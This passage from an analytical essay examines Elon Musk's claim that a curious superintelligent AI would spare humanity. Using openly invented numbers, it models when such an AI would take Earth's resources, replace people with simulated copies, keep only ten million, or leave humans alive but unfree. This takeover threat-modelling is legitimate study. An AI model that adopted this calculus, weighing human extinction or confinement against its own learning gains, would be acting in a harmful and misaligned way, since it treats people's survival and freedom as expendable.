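An archive or a scan preserves what people were like on one date, but only living people keep changing and doing new things. Extinction is also irreversible, and the AI can't be sure that it has learned everything it wants to know about them. A later upgrade might let it find patterns it had missed, or a new theory might raise questions that only living people could answer.

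Sparing people may also take few resources, because Earth receives so little of the Sun's light. In the same interview, which co-interviewer John Collison published on Cheeky Pint, Musk estimated that an economy using a millionth of the Sun's energy would be roughly 100,000 times as large as Earth's today. On that estimate, an AI could leave people an economy as large as the present one by giving up 0.001% of the total.

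A curious AI would accept this argument if living people taught it more than their resources would teach it elsewhere. In symbols, it would leave them alone if

$$(1-f)\,g > c\,m$$

Here *g* is the learning progress people offer the AI in a year, and *f* is the fraction of it the AI could get from copies of people instead. The amount of resources people use in a year is *c*, and *m* is the learning progress the AI would get from one more unit of resources elsewhere.

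### An illustrative comparison

Nobody has measured these quantities, so the numbers below are invented. They show which assumptions matter, but they don't predict what a real AI would do. Suppose Earth provides 1,000 units of resources a year, people use all of them, and the AI counts its learning progress in points.

| Source | Resources used per year | Points per unit at first | Points per unit later |
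|---|---|---|---|
| Living people | 1,000 | 20 | 0.1 |
| Archived records | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| Simulated people | 100 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Self-made worlds | As many as the AI likes | 3 | 3 |

At first, when the AI knows little about people, it learns by far the most per unit of resources from archives. It also learns more per unit from living people than it would from worlds it makes itself. Later it has learned most of what the archives contain, but living people still offer 100 points a year through renewal, or 0.1 per unit. The AI's first simulations of people are poor, but it learns half as much from later ones as from living people, using a tenth of the resources. The table also assumes that self-made worlds never lose their value, which the experiments with self-teaching systems don't establish.

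With these numbers, people are safe at first and then in danger. If we ignore the copies for now, people later teach the AI 100 points a year, while it could gain 3,000 by spending Earth's resources on its own worlds. Renewal would have to be 30 times as fast to match that, and stay that fast by the AI's standards even as the AI learned how cultures tend to change.

If every unit of resources always brings 3 points, an AI that controls a billion planets still gains 2,900 points a year by taking Earth. That gain is tiny compared with what the AI already has, but a maximiser has no reason to turn it down. Earth's small share of the total resources protects people only if the AI gains less from each further unit as it expands, or if it cares about people for some other reason.

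Suppose instead that returns diminish, so that with 100 times Earth's resources, one more unit brings only a tenth as much. With 900 times Earth's resources, it brings a thirtieth as much, or 0.1 points, the same as people offer. A millionth of the Sun's output is about 2,200 times the sunlight that reaches Earth. An AI with that much would get only 0.06 points from one more unit, so it would learn more by leaving Earth to people. Musk's point about identical robots is an example of diminishing returns, because a thousand copies of one machine would teach the AI little more than the first. Zvi Mowshowitz's reply also applies, because the more ways the AI can find to vary its robots and worlds, the more slowly its returns fall, and the more resources it needs before it can spare Earth at no loss.

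### Copies, patience and a smaller population

The simulated people can reverse this result again. If copies teach the AI half of what living people would, the living add only the other half, which is 50 points a year or 0.05 per unit. That is less than 0.06, so an AI using a millionth of the Sun's output would take Earth after all. The same would happen if the copies taught it only a little over a third of what living people would.

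Copies may not be that good, however. The best simulations of individuals predict survey answers fairly well but choices in economic games badly, and a copy of someone living today may not predict what their grandchildren will invent. More faithful copies would probably use more resources. The AI would also need living people to compare with its copies to tell how far the copies had drifted. Alexander's prediction that the AI would scan people and then destroy them is therefore most plausible if crude copies are enough for its purposes.

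The result also depends on how patient the AI is, because it would have to grow before it could spare Earth cheaply. Suppose that there are no copies and that, once people have become less instructive, the AI needs another 30 years to build its industries in space. Until then, sparing people costs it 2,900 points a year. Afterwards, suppose that Earth's resources would add practically nothing to what it has, while people still bring 100 points a year. If the AI values a point next year at γ times a point now, waiting pays when

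$$100\,\gamma^{30} > 2{,}900\,(1-\gamma^{30})$$

This requires γ to be above about 0.9989, which means the AI discounts the future by less than about 0.11% a year. An AI that discounts by more than that takes Earth at once. An AI that doesn't discount the future at all loses 87,000 points over the 30 years, recovers them over the next 870 years, and gains from then on.

Discounting weakens the argument from irreversibility in the same way. Suppose the AI could make a discovery in a thousand years, but only if people still existed. At a discount rate of 0.1% a year, the discovery would be worth 37% of its full value today. At 1%, it would be worth about one part in 23,000. An impatient AI might therefore consider the loss of people unimportant even if it knew that it could never bring them back.

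The AI could also keep a smaller population, rather than all of humanity or none of it, the only options compared so far. Ten million people would use only 1.25 of the 1,000 units. People resemble each other, so suppose these ten million still produced a tenth of the renewal, or 10 points a year. That is 8 points per unit, more than self-made worlds offer even before the AI has expanded into space. The remaining 7.99 billion people would add 90 points for almost 999 units, or 0.09 per unit.

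Under these assumptions, the case for keeping ten million people is about 90 times as strong as the case for keeping the rest. Irreversibility also favours the smaller group, since ten million people are more than enough to keep the species going. Copies would weaken both cases, but the AI might still keep the ten million to check its copies against.

### Alive, free and well off

People kept alive by an AI could still lack freedom, wellbeing or both. Musk's own comparisons illustrate this. A chimpanzee in a reserve lives mostly as it likes, but it can't expand its territory and usually gets no medical care. A pet dog may be healthy and content, but its owner decides where it lives and whether it breeds. When his interviewer from The Economist reminded him of a decade-old remark that humans would at best be pet Labradors, Musk answered that Labradors are "pretty happy creatures".

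If curiosity about people did last, it would most clearly support keeping some of them alive, and would give weaker support to their freedom. The AI would learn little from people whose every action it dictated, beyond the effects of its own orders, so it would have reason to leave at least some people alone. This freedom from interference wouldn't include a say in what the AI does or permission to build a rival to it. A good experimenter also compares an undisturbed group with a disturbed one, so the AI might leave some people free so that it could compare them with others it controlled.

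Curiosity gives an AI very little reason to protect human welfare. Musk's example of Tesla's simulations suggests why, because ordinary safe journeys taught the engineers nothing. An AI that already knew how comfortable people behave might learn more from a famine or a panic than from another prosperous year. It would need people healthy enough to keep producing new culture, but people have done that even in severe poverty. Musk's forecast of abundance depends on AI and robots working to satisfy human wants. He told Kamath, in the conversation that The Singju Post transcribed, that AI and robots will eventually run out of things to do for people and will then work for themselves.

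By late 2026, Musk wanted AI to have more than curiosity. He told The Economist that it should care about humanity and want people to be happy. In an interview that Tablet magazine released on December 1, he said society should protect freedom of action and thought and "try to imbue AI with those values", as Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026) reports. An AI that really held these values would have reason to keep people free and well off, even those it had nothing more to learn from. But programming them means deciding whose morality to use, the problem that made Musk prefer curiosity in 2023. In the Tablet interview, he called them American values and acknowledged that much of the world doesn't share them.

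He also gave Tablet a practical reason for an AI to keep people. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Fears Losing Kids and His Mind Most* (2026), he suggested that humans cope well with conditions on Earth and could serve as a safeguard if digital systems proved vulnerable. An AI that accepted this would keep people healthy and skilled enough to repair it, at least until it could build a better backup. It wouldn't need to find them interesting, and might prefer them to be predictable.
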